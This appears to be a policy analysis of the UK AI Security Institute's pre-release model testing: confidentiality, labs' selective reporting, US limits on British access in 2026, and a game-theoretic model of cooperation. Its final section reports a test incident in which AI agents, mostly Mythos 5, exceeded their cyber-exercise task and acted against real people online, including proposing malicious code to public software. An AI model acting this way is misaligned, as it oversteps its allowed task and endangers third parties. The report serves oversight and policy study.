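Suppose testers find, seven days before a launch, that a model gives novices reliable help with making a pathogen. UK AISI would tell the lab, which would decide what to do. An immediate public warning could be a mistake, because the finding might be wrong, and a false alarm would harm the lab and make the next warning less credible. In an October 2024 post, the institute estimated that even its lightest automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and its deepest took several weeks.

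Keeping a finding confidential is reasonable while the lab checks it and works on a fix, but much harder to defend if the lab launches the model without fixing the danger. Other people then bear the risk, and the commercial reason for silence has mostly gone. The government could say that it had found a serious unresolved danger without describing how to exploit it.

Whether the government can tell the public about a serious danger in a lab's model may depend on the unpublished terms of its agreement with the lab. If a binding confidentiality clause had no exception for serious danger, ministers would have to choose between keeping quiet and breaking the agreement. English courts recognise a public-interest defence for breach of confidence, but officials would have to decide within days whether to rely on it. By disclosing the danger, they would also risk losing access to the lab's next model.

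Officials may also be unable to tell the lab everything. In October 2024 UK AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might relate to national security. If a finding depends on secret intelligence about what a terrorist group lacks, the lab may get a warning too vague to act on.

### A lab that quotes only the favourable findings

The published memoranda do not forbid a lab from reporting UK AISI's findings selectively. Suppose UK AISI finds that a model gives little help with weapons, but also gets past the model's safeguards within an hour. The lab's system card could mention only the weapons result, which would be accurate but misleading.

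No lab has been publicly shown to have left the UK AI Security Institute's findings out of a system card, but only the lab and the institute would know about such an omission. OpenAI and Anthropic have published faults in their own safeguards, though mostly ones they had since fixed or reduced. A lab has more reason to leave out a fault that it could not fix before launch.

Charnock and colleagues point out that testers with lasting access to the same model can repeat a test, which makes it harder for a developer to report only the best runs of its own tests. But if a lab reports the government's results selectively, UK AISI has to be free to publish the rest.

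Before it receives a model, the institute already writes down its planned tests, its methods and the kind of headline results it expects to report. If it published the list of subjects covered by the tests, but not the questions or methods, when the lab released the model, readers could see if the lab's model card covered biology but omitted safeguards.

### Parliament asks which models the institute has tested

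In January 2026 Narayan declined to say whether UK AISI had seen the newest models from four companies before release. He was then asked whether the institute had assessed Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for harms before launch. He replied that it regularly tested models "across leading labs" and again refused to give a running commentary (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026). Asked next what information the department held on the institute's assessment of Grok, he did not say whether there had been an assessment (Parallel Parliament).

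Grok, like the models in the earlier question, was already on sale, and an attacker can try a released model without knowing what officials have tested.

The government has also been willing to comment when the news was good. In September 2026, when asked about Anthropic's latest model, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In October Narayan said that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not name the other models, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The Prime Minister's office published the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell the day after it was dated. Ministers are entitled to release this information, but Parliament ends up with a list of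 tested models that ministers have chosen.

MPs have also had difficulty questioning the testers directly. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the date UK AISI eventually offered his committee fell during the party conference recess, when members would be unavailable.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already sees classified material about the intelligence agencies and publishes reports with the sensitive passages removed. Ministers could similarly give a committee a confidential list of every model UK AISI had tested, with dates. MPs could then judge whether voluntary access was working without revealing which lab had refused.

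### Rules that would allow more disclosure

UK AISI could publish a short entry for each model it tests, when the lab releases the model or soon afterwards. The entry would give the version tested, the dates, the subjects covered and the depth of access, perhaps using the three levels that Charnock and colleagues propose. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have shown that the testers had less than a week to test it. It would not reveal any jailbreaks or any part of the model's design.

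This would require little of the labs that signed the Seoul commitments, since they have already promised to disclose whether governments took part in their testing. But if a major model had no entry, journalists and MPs would ask the lab and the minister why. Some labs might resist for that reason, but a cooperative lab would benefit because less cooperative rivals could no longer appear equally open. Models that a lab never releases would need different treatment, such as an entry that only a parliamentary committee could see.

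Findings need more protection than the basic facts about a test, but that protection could have a time limit. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. UK AISI could use a similar period for jailbreaks, with extensions when a fix takes longer, but keep knowledge about weapons secret indefinitely. If labs have a right of publication review, the agreements could limit it to factual errors, trade secrets and security, and give the lab a fixed number of days to respond. UK AISI could state in its report whether the lab had asked for any omissions.

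To prevent selective quotation, a rule could require any lab that cites UK AISI's findings in public to agree in advance that the institute may publish its own summary, including the bad results and the limits of the test. Labs could still choose complete confidentiality, but they would have to give up the credit for having undergone a government test.

The agreements could also let ministers warn the public, without giving technical details, if a lab releases a model despite a serious danger that UK AISI has reported. Labs would probably resist this provision most, because a minister might act on a weak result or for political reasons. Requiring the institute's director to confirm the finding in writing, and giving the lab a day or two to reply, would reduce that risk.

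The business committee heard that outside evaluators lack guaranteed access and that reporting arrangements are fragmented, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Ministers could start by publishing the standard text of a testing agreement, with any lab's technical details removed. MPs could then check whether a lab has a veto over publication.

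## How Washington interrupted British access in autumn 2026

An agreement between UK AISI and a lab does not bind the lab's own government. During the summer of 2026, the Trump administration took increasing control over who could use the newest American models. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from British testers until American agencies had finished with them. Public documents record several steps that led to the request, but only anonymous sources have described the request.

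### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days.

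The order places those 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the 30 days only as coming before public release. UK AISI usually gets a model in the last weeks before launch, so under the order's wording it could have to wait until the Americans had finished. The order does not mention allied governments or their testers. Under the order, trusted partners should promote innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which fits software makers and power companies better than a foreign testing body.

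The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. In principle, a lab could decline to take part, or give a model to UK AISI and Washington on the same day.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration used a compulsory power. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an export control directive telling it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but meant for general use, on 9 June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes the directive.

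Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The department first cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the ban had also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries.

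The legal basis was open to question. On 18 June the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) asked the department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in export control law. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

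The directive, as RUSI quotes it, makes no exception for allied governments. On 16 June, while it was in force, a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before release, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. The statement left unclear whether the testers could still use them. They had access to Mythos 5 by 25 July, when it began the unauthorised activity that UK AISI disclosed in August. Anthropic's notice that the controls had ended mentioned only "a set of US organizations", so it evidently left out the British testers' access.

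### Requests, partner lists and an unpublished framework

The administration treated OpenAI more gently. In late June it asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request had no legal force, but OpenAI complied, two weeks after Anthropic had lost two products to an order. Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", and the company did not release GPT-5.6 more widely until 9 July. A CNN story carried by the local broadcaster KEYT noted that the request had come from the White House and the order to Anthropic from the Commerce Department, and that companies were unsure who was in charge.

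In July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their strongest cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed the report. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said the companies were participating voluntarily.

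On 4 August White House staff met the companies to discuss the review framework that the June order had called for. Three sources told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. By 9 September organisations on the left and right were jointly asking for the framework's text, Semafor reported.

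GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports that the review would cover only closed models, citing three people familiar with the discussions. UK AISI cannot test those models before release without the developer's help. British officials outside the process could not read the rules that would decide how long their testers might have to wait.

The two countries' testers were still cooperating that summer. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) mentions their joint July evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K3.

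### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given UK AISI the model before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. This is more fairly described as Anthropic's first publicly known lapse since it began regular pre-release testing with the institute in mid-2024. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times called it the first time any developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, but Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release in 2025. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* made the narrower claim that Anthropic had never done so before, but Politico had reported in 2024 that Claude 3 was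 released without British testing.

On 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested in advance.

Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, confirmed the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne's Business and Trade Committee that month, writing that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Byrne's letter of 7 September had asked only for a meeting. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes de Zoete as adding that the institute was in "daily conversation" with companies including Anthropic and had long-standing arrangements to test the major developers' models. He also cited the Astra test as evidence that the institute still saw models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

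The letter is the best evidence of what happened, because a named official wrote it to a parliamentary committee. It does not include Anthropic's reason for keeping the model in the United States. De Zoete's answer also did not make clear an important difference between UK AISI and other foreign organisations. The others may have lost a useful tool, but UK AISI lost the chance to compare a new model with the earlier ones it had tested.

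ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also did not have Mythos 5.1, though it began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the British exclusion a "worrying precedent" and argued that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If he is right, an American-only review leaves the search for faults to the team with less capacity.

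### The White House request, reported on 24 September

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its anonymous sources, a senior administration official and a person with knowledge of the matter, said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy and helped design the June framework.

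According to the official, the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before the companies shared them with partners. The official said this was because "they're American companies" and that it had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If the official was right, the policy predated the previous day's news that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website.

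Nobody confirmed the story on the record. According to the Greek news site Enikos, which recounts Politico's report, Anthropic declined to comment and the White House and OpenAI did not immediately respond. A British spokesperson said that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that Britain would keep working with the United States. Bloomberg also reported that the administration had told the two labs to withhold models until American authorities judged them secure.

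The reports did not establish which models UK AISI had missed. ITPro linked the request to the launches of 22 September, but the institute may already have tested some of those models. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The only missed model that a named official has confirmed is Mythos 5.1, which came out more than three weeks before the Politico story.

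### The reversal of 11 and 12 October

By the evening of 11 October, the Telegraph was reporting that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called this a big win for Britain. The newspaper credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister.

Narayan gave the government's account the next day at Imperial College London, saying it had worked with Washington and the labs "to retain access" for UK AISI to the most powerful models before their release. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying these talks took place at the UN General Assembly in New York and at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the King had hosted AI developers.

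The word "retain" suggests that Britain never fully lost its access, whereas the press described a ban and its reversal. The minister had declined to confirm that access was lost, so he could hardly announce that it had been restored. The wording also let him avoid criticising Washington in the speech that announced US cooperation.

He said the institute was now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The only model he named is made by Google, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that those two companies had resumed sharing their models.

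Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was "very confident" that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models. He did not announce a written agreement with the United States, and the accounts of the reversal do not quote a named American official. It is unclear whether Washington dropped its demand to go first, shortened its review or agreed that British testers could work at the same time.

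Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days, from Politico's report on 24 September to the Telegraph's on 11 October. Those are the dates the stories were published, and access may have stopped and resumed on other days. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days, and the anonymous official's remark implies that the policy began even earlier. Narayan did not say when the models had arrived.

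The table separates what documents and named people have confirmed from what rests on other reporting.

| Claim | Documents and named speakers | Anonymous or unattributed reports |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete's letter, which cites Anthropic's own statement | Financial Times |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | None | Politico's two sources; Bloomberg |
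| The request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision | None | Implied by the official quoted in Politico; stated as fact by LBC |
| UK AISI missed other models | None | Suggested by several outlets, without proof for any particular model |
| Washington changed its policy | Narayan credits talks with the US government | The Telegraph |
| UK AISI was testing new models on 12 October | Narayan, who named only Gemini 4 Argon | None needed |

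### What has been confirmed since

The clearest confirmation that UK AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI before its release is the Zero Energy test in November. Any American review left the British testers a little time before the launch.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that on 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic published a joint review of the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. The review shows that the two were working closely, but on a model the institute already had.

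Anthropic has since announced Mythos 5.2 and opened applications for Mythos 5.1 to security teams through a verification programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newer model as available to "vetted organizations". There appears to be no public confirmation that UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release or ever received Mythos 5.1. The restoration of access is therefore only probable for Anthropic, though it is well established for the other company.

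Political relations recovered quickly. By 24 October OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were backing the government's Biosecurity Lab. Matt Clifford, by then Anthropic's head of international affairs, applauded the government's "foresight" on the company's behalf (Reid 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*).

The American framework was still voluntary in mid-November, according to MeriTalk, but two members of Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, want to replace it. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. MeriTalk's account does not mention allied testers. If the bill became law and regulators treated sharing a model with UK AISI as a release, UK AISI could wait up to 60 days for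 access. If regulators did not, it could test during the NSA's review and might have more time than it does now.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left UK AISI out, and according to Bloomberg's report in NDTV Profit, it did not give the institute a reason either. Three overlapping explanations have circulated.

Anthropic may have made the choice itself. Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, so the company had reason to limit the number of users. It might also have resented UK AISI's August account of Mythos 5's misconduct. But adding a government testing body to the outside partners carries little risk, and the institute had received earlier models of the same class. Resentment is also unlikely, since the joint review in October covered the incident that had embarrassed the company.

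Anthropic's launch announcement suggests that Washington influenced who got access. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, as soon as possible, which it would have had little need to do if it could choose its partners alone. The statement is consistent with CNBC's July report about partner lists and the official's claim that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic also had more to fear from Washington than most companies, having been through the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation and the June directive.

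On this evidence, an American request or standing policy is the most likely explanation. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated as fact that Washington's request led Anthropic to stop the British review. No named person has said so, and the request Politico described may have been a later one.

The main difficulty for this explanation is that OpenAI shared its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with UK AISI in the same weeks. That makes a complete ban on sharing new models with Britain unlikely. But the official described a rule about who goes first, and OpenAI may have finished the American review early enough for UK AISI to test the model next. The company tended to talk to Washington early. A source told Axios in June that it had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the directive to Anthropic.

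British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, agreed, and called a British AI strategy relying on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset, and that a British-led network of testers could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

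The limits on foreign users in June and September support McBride's view of American policy. They are weaker evidence about the companies, since OpenAI shared Astra and Anthropic said it wanted to admit more partners. The October reversal suggests that exclusion was not a settled policy, although it doesn't refute a two-year forecast. The administration's stated aim was to secure American systems first, which puts allies at a disadvantage even if the purpose was not to protect American business.

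### Whose consent access needs

Legally, UK AISI needs only the lab's agreement to test an unreleased model, unless American export controls apply. In practice, it also needs the lab's home government not to object. Washington can allow or block access, but it cannot supply the model itself. Anthropic can still refuse if the White House approves British testing, and an American promise to Narayan does not commit any company.

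The White House request was voluntary in the same sense as British access, since a lab could apparently have refused it without breaking the law. But according to Politico, it forced the labs to choose between shutting out UK AISI and angering the White House. Refusing Britain could have brought disappointment and perhaps a less friendly attitude to regulation, whereas the United States had shown in June that it could take a company's products off the market within hours. RUSI had warned that month that governments can also command what companies offer voluntarily.

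Washington's control probably extends beyond the two companies in the reports. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, and Google said in July that it had given the US government one of its cyber models before release. Nobody has reported a request to keep Google's models from Britain, but the official's reason, that the developers are American companies, would also apply to Google.

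British ministers could not enforce access, so they negotiated with both the labs and the White House. Narayan said at Imperial College that he would not accept a future in which Britain depended on technology it could not understand or control, and he promised more British AI infrastructure. But however much Britain builds, it will still depend on American technology to test American models.

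## What keeps the cooperation stable and what breaks it

No publicly known agreement requires labs to give UK AISI access to their AI models, so they decide again with each new one. The September request from Washington showed that a third party can change that decision. A simple model of the decision helps explain why labs have usually granted access and which changes would make them refuse.

### The lab's choice at each release

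Suppose a lab releases a series of models and, for each one, either grants UK AISI access or withholds it. By granting access, the lab loses C, which covers delay, staff time and the risk of a leak, and gains T, the value to the lab of what the testers find. A lab in good standing with ministers also gains G at each release, from lighter regulation, more receptive ministers and public credit. One refusal permanently ends its good standing, but ministers react only afterwards, so the lab still gains G for that release.

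The lab values a gain at the next release at a fraction d of the same gain today, a gain at the release after that at d × d, and so on. If d is 0, only the current launch matters to the lab, and if d is close to 1, later launches matter almost as much.

If T is at least as large as C, the lab grants access for its own reasons and needs no goodwill. The harder case is a lab for which testing costs more than it brings. If this lab always grants access, it gets G + T − C at every release. Adding up all the releases, each discounted by d, gives a total of (G + T − C) / (1 − d). If it refuses, it gets G now and nothing afterwards, because without good standing it has no reason to pay for testing. Granting is therefore at least as good as refusing when

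(G + T − C) / (1 − d) ≥ G.

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and cancelling G leaves

d ≥ (C − T) / G.

Access continues as long as the net burden of testing, divided by the value of good standing, does not exceed the weight the lab gives to its next release. The numbers in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Invented case | C | T | G | Net cost of granting | Smallest d that keeps access going |
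|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Goodwill is worth less | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| The lab's home government adds a penalty of 5 for granting | 15 | 6 | 8 | 9 | None (the formula gives 1.125) |

In the last case the lab loses 1 at every release even while it keeps its good standing, so it gains nothing by being patient. Britain would have to raise G above 9 just to make access possible. Getting the penalty removed was easier, and that is roughly what ministers tried to do in the autumn of 2026.

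The weight d depends on the lab's patience and on how likely it thinks British goodwill is to still matter at its next release. OpenAI released two Astra models about ten weeks apart, and few companies discount the future much over that time. If a lab discounts the next release by 5% for time and sees a 30% chance that its good standing will no longer matter by then, its d is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. That is enough in the starting case but not in the second. A lab that expects the next year to settle which company leads the industry would have an even lower d.

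T also has to be measured against the alternatives, because British testing adds little if METR or another private tester can find the same faults. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, and warn that UK AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. They point to Inspect, the institute's open-source software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent testers use. Inspect gives UK AISI standing among testers, but it adds little to the reward for granting access because a lab can download it without sharing a model.

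Work on safeguards is probably the most stable part of the cooperation because its T may be close to or above its C. Capability testing just before a launch usually has a higher C and a lower T.

How much a lab loses by giving access also varies from one launch to the next. In the starting case, keeping its good standing is worth 4 to the lab at each later release. With a d of 0.6, that adds up to 6 today. The lab will therefore accept a net loss of 4 at an ordinary launch, but will refuse if a rival's announcement raises the loss to 9. If labs behave this way, refusals should cluster at the most contested launches, which are often the ones the government most wants to test. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this pattern, since Google shared it with UK AISI only after releasing it and claiming a wide lead over its competitors. However, OpenAI gave UK AISI its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before release, which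 does not fit.

### Whether Britain would punish a refusal

This model of the cooperation assumes that ministers permanently withdraw their goodwill after one refusal. They have little reason to do this. Punishing a lab doesn't recover the AI model it withheld, and it makes the lab less likely to share the next one, which ministers might otherwise get in a few months. The lab can work this out in advance, which weakens the threat of punishment.

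If ministers punish only some refusals, the lab needs to care more about the future to keep granting access. With the starting numbers, the condition becomes d ≥ 1 / (1 + q), where q is the chance that the lab loses its good standing after a refusal. The minimum d is 0.5 if punishment is certain, as before, but rises to 0.67 if the chance is one in two, 0.8 if it is one in four, and 0.91 if it is one in ten.

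Short punishments have a similar effect. Suppose ministers always react but forgive the lab after a single release. By refusing, the lab saves 4 now and loses 4 at the next release. That later loss is worth less than 4 today, so no d below 1 keeps the lab cooperating. If ministers forgive it after two releases, the minimum d is about 0.62.

The public record suggests q is low. Ministers did not complain publicly when Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and they signed a wider memorandum with Google DeepMind later that year. ITPro counted the reports of late September 2026 as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing, although no official has confirmed the second case. UK AISI's director responded to the first case by telling MPs about the institute's daily contact with companies including Anthropic. By late October, Anthropic was a partner in the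 government's Biosecurity Lab. Officials may have been firmer in private, and they had good reason to be lenient with a company that was probably responding to American pressure. Still, other labs could see no penalty for refusing.

If labs expected no penalty and the burdens of testing outweighed the benefits, they would have stopped sharing models, but most of the time they have kept sharing them. One explanation is that the benefits justify the burdens, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. Another is that the penalties come from people whom ministers do not control. Sixty parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newspapers reported Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 within days. Bad publicity is a more credible threat than the loss of official goodwill because ministers can forgive a lab but cannot stop newspapers from criticising it.

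The press and Parliament can punish a lab for refusing access only if they know it refused. A minister who declines to say which models the institute has tested withholds the evidence they need. If the government published a list of tested models, refusals would be more likely to become known, and the government would not have to punish anyone itself.

### Rival launches and token access

The model treats each lab in isolation, but much of the cost of delay depends on what rivals do. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic launched models on the same day. If both had waited three weeks for testing, neither would have lost ground to the other, but if only one had waited, its rival would have had three weeks to win its customers.

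Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab loses 4 by testing when all its rivals wait too and 10 when any of them doesn't. With T at 6, testing leaves the lab 2 better off if they all wait, so it would share its model even if British goodwill were worthless. If one rival stops waiting, testing leaves the lab 4 worse off, and it will continue only if it values goodwill enough to make up the difference. One lab's refusal to wait can therefore lead others to refuse. There is no public evidence that Meta or xAI gave UK AISI early access, so the labs that do share their models may already have competitors that aren't waiting.

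Labs can also reduce the cost by giving less access. The choice in the model is all or nothing, but a lab can hand over a near-final version for five days. Suppose this costs the lab 3 instead of 10, and what it learns is worth 2 instead of 6. The net cost falls from 4 to 1. If ministers and reporters treat a short test the same as a full one, the lab keeps the full G, and the smallest d that keeps access going falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

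Access on those terms would be very stable, but the government would learn little from it. Competition may therefore lead labs to shorten tests more often than refuse them, which fits the week or less that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The length and depth of access are better signs of trouble than the number of models tested.

The government can also keep the cooperation stable by testing what the labs want tested. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that many evaluators thought current practices suited companies better than the public or regulators. It argued that commercial incentives lead companies to favour tests of performance and reputational risk over tests of harms to society. Choosing tests to suit the labs raises T, but the government may give up some of the information it set up its own institute to get.

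### Changes of minister, director and staff

Goodwill depends partly on particular people, and most of those on the British side have changed. Three prime ministers have held office since the Downing Street meeting of May 2023. Ilott was UK AISI's director in November 2024 and, according to AISI, Adam Beaumont was in December 2025. De Zoete signed the letters of autumn 2026. A lab that does a favour for one minister cannot be sure that the next will remember it, which lowers d.

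Turnover can also help a lab that has refused, since a new minister has less reason to resent a refusal made to a predecessor. Either way, turnover weakens the link between what a lab does now and how the government treats it later.

Signed documents reduce the problem. Google DeepMind's memorandum lasts 36 months, into late 2028, so it should outlast several appointments even though no court would enforce it. Experience also helps. OpenAI had to do custom engineering to open its systems to UK AISI, but it should not have to repeat all of it for each model. This lowers C for later releases, provided that the people who know how the arrangement works stay or leave good records.

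The American institute has changed even more. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the institute's director was hired and fired within days in April and that his successor resigned after a few months. Since then it has had no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research. It has also been renamed from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House.

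A weaker American institute makes UK AISI's testing more valuable to the labs, but British testers also lose a steady partner for joint tests. An institute closer to the White House makes it easier for the administration to insist on testing models first.

### Research on voluntary agreements

Economists and political scientists have studied similar bargains in environmental policy, where companies agree to pollute less and governments hold off on passing a law. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models an agreement that firms join because they might otherwise face legislation. Each firm compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that it passes.

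The same comparison can be used to estimate one part of G. Suppose a law on frontier AI would cost a lab 40 per release, another invented figure. If the lab's refusal would raise the chance of such a law from 10% to 30%, the lab's good standing is worth 8, as in the starting case. If refusal would raise the chance only to 15%, good standing is worth 2, which is less than the net cost of access, 4, so the lab would refuse at any d.

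The threat of a law influences a lab to the extent that the lab's own behaviour changes the chance of that law, and the effect may be very small. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, point out that a threat against a whole industry creates a free-rider problem, since a company can leave the effort to others and still escape the law. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so each one's conduct affects the chance of a law more than it would in an industry of hundreds of firms. But a lab could also reason that ministers will not legislate as long as two or three others cooperate.

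Companies can also influence the threat of legislation. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models a green lobby and a polluters' lobby that compete to influence the legislature, which determines the probability of a law. In this model, an agreement that improves on having none always emerges, and it is more efficient than the pollution limit a law would have imposed. This is encouraging for voluntary schemes, but the result depends on a legislature that might actually pass a law.

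*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) studied voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries. The "shadow of hierarchy" is the prospect that the state will step in if companies fail to act. It found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once they had headed off the law, they carried out their promises under much weaker pressure, and the two industries performed differently because their markets rewarded compliance differently. On this account, when a voluntary scheme succeeds, legislation becomes less likely and companies have less reason to cooperate.

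A credible threat does not guarantee success either. Meyer examined self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves goods in the same container by ship, rail and road. Companies thought the European Commission's threat to legislate was very credible, and public bodies had fairly strong control over the process. In theory, the companies should have delivered, but they did not.

Britain's attempts to reduce salt in food include a success and a failure in the same industry. From 2003 the Food Standards Agency pressed manufacturers to cut salt, though no law required it. The agency published targets for many kinds of food, checked progress and later tightened the targets. Adults' average salt intake fell from about 9.5 grams a day in 2000–01 to about 8.1 grams in 2011. Campaigners credited the targets, the monitoring and the companies' belief that ministers might regulate if progress stalled.

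In 2011 a new government brought salt reduction into its Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies chose from a list of pledges. Ministers presented the deal as an alternative to regulation. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine who evaluated it found that many pledges committed companies to things they were already doing. Researchers including a team at Imperial College London later estimated that men's daily salt intake in England fell by 0.20 grams a year before the deal and 0.11 grams a year afterwards. Part of the slowdown may have come from manufacturers having made the easiest cuts first, rather than from the deal.

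Like the early salt programme, UK AISI's arrangement has a public body with technical staff who can tell whether a company's product has improved, but it lets each company largely decide what to offer, as the Responsibility Deal did. Outsiders usually cannot find out whether a lab gave the institute a model before release, or for how long, whereas anyone could measure the salt in a loaf of bread.

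The threat of legislation does not explain the history of AI access very well. Labs made their promises in 2023, before Labour had offered voters binding regulation, and OpenAI's deepest work with the institute took place between May and August 2025, when the promised bill had already been delayed. The threat may have helped in mid-2024, when Anthropic began regular pre-release testing and Labour was about to win an election. But if it had been the main pressure, access should have worsened as the bill became less likely, and there is little sign of that before September 2026. The market incentives that Héritier and Eckert describe look more important, because a lab that sells to banks and hospitals has its own reasons to want working safeguards.

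### The accident of July 2026

An accident during testing can increase the drawbacks of access and reduce its benefits. On the morning of 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems. AI agents in a cyber exercise, mostly running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations online.

AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), and found no resulting harm outside the tests. In the most serious case, a person reviewing a proposed change to a piece of public software recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

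The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the labs' cyber filters, had not told the agents what they must not do online, and had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Errors in some tasks also led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. These conditions do not explain all of the behaviour, since in some runs the agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed.

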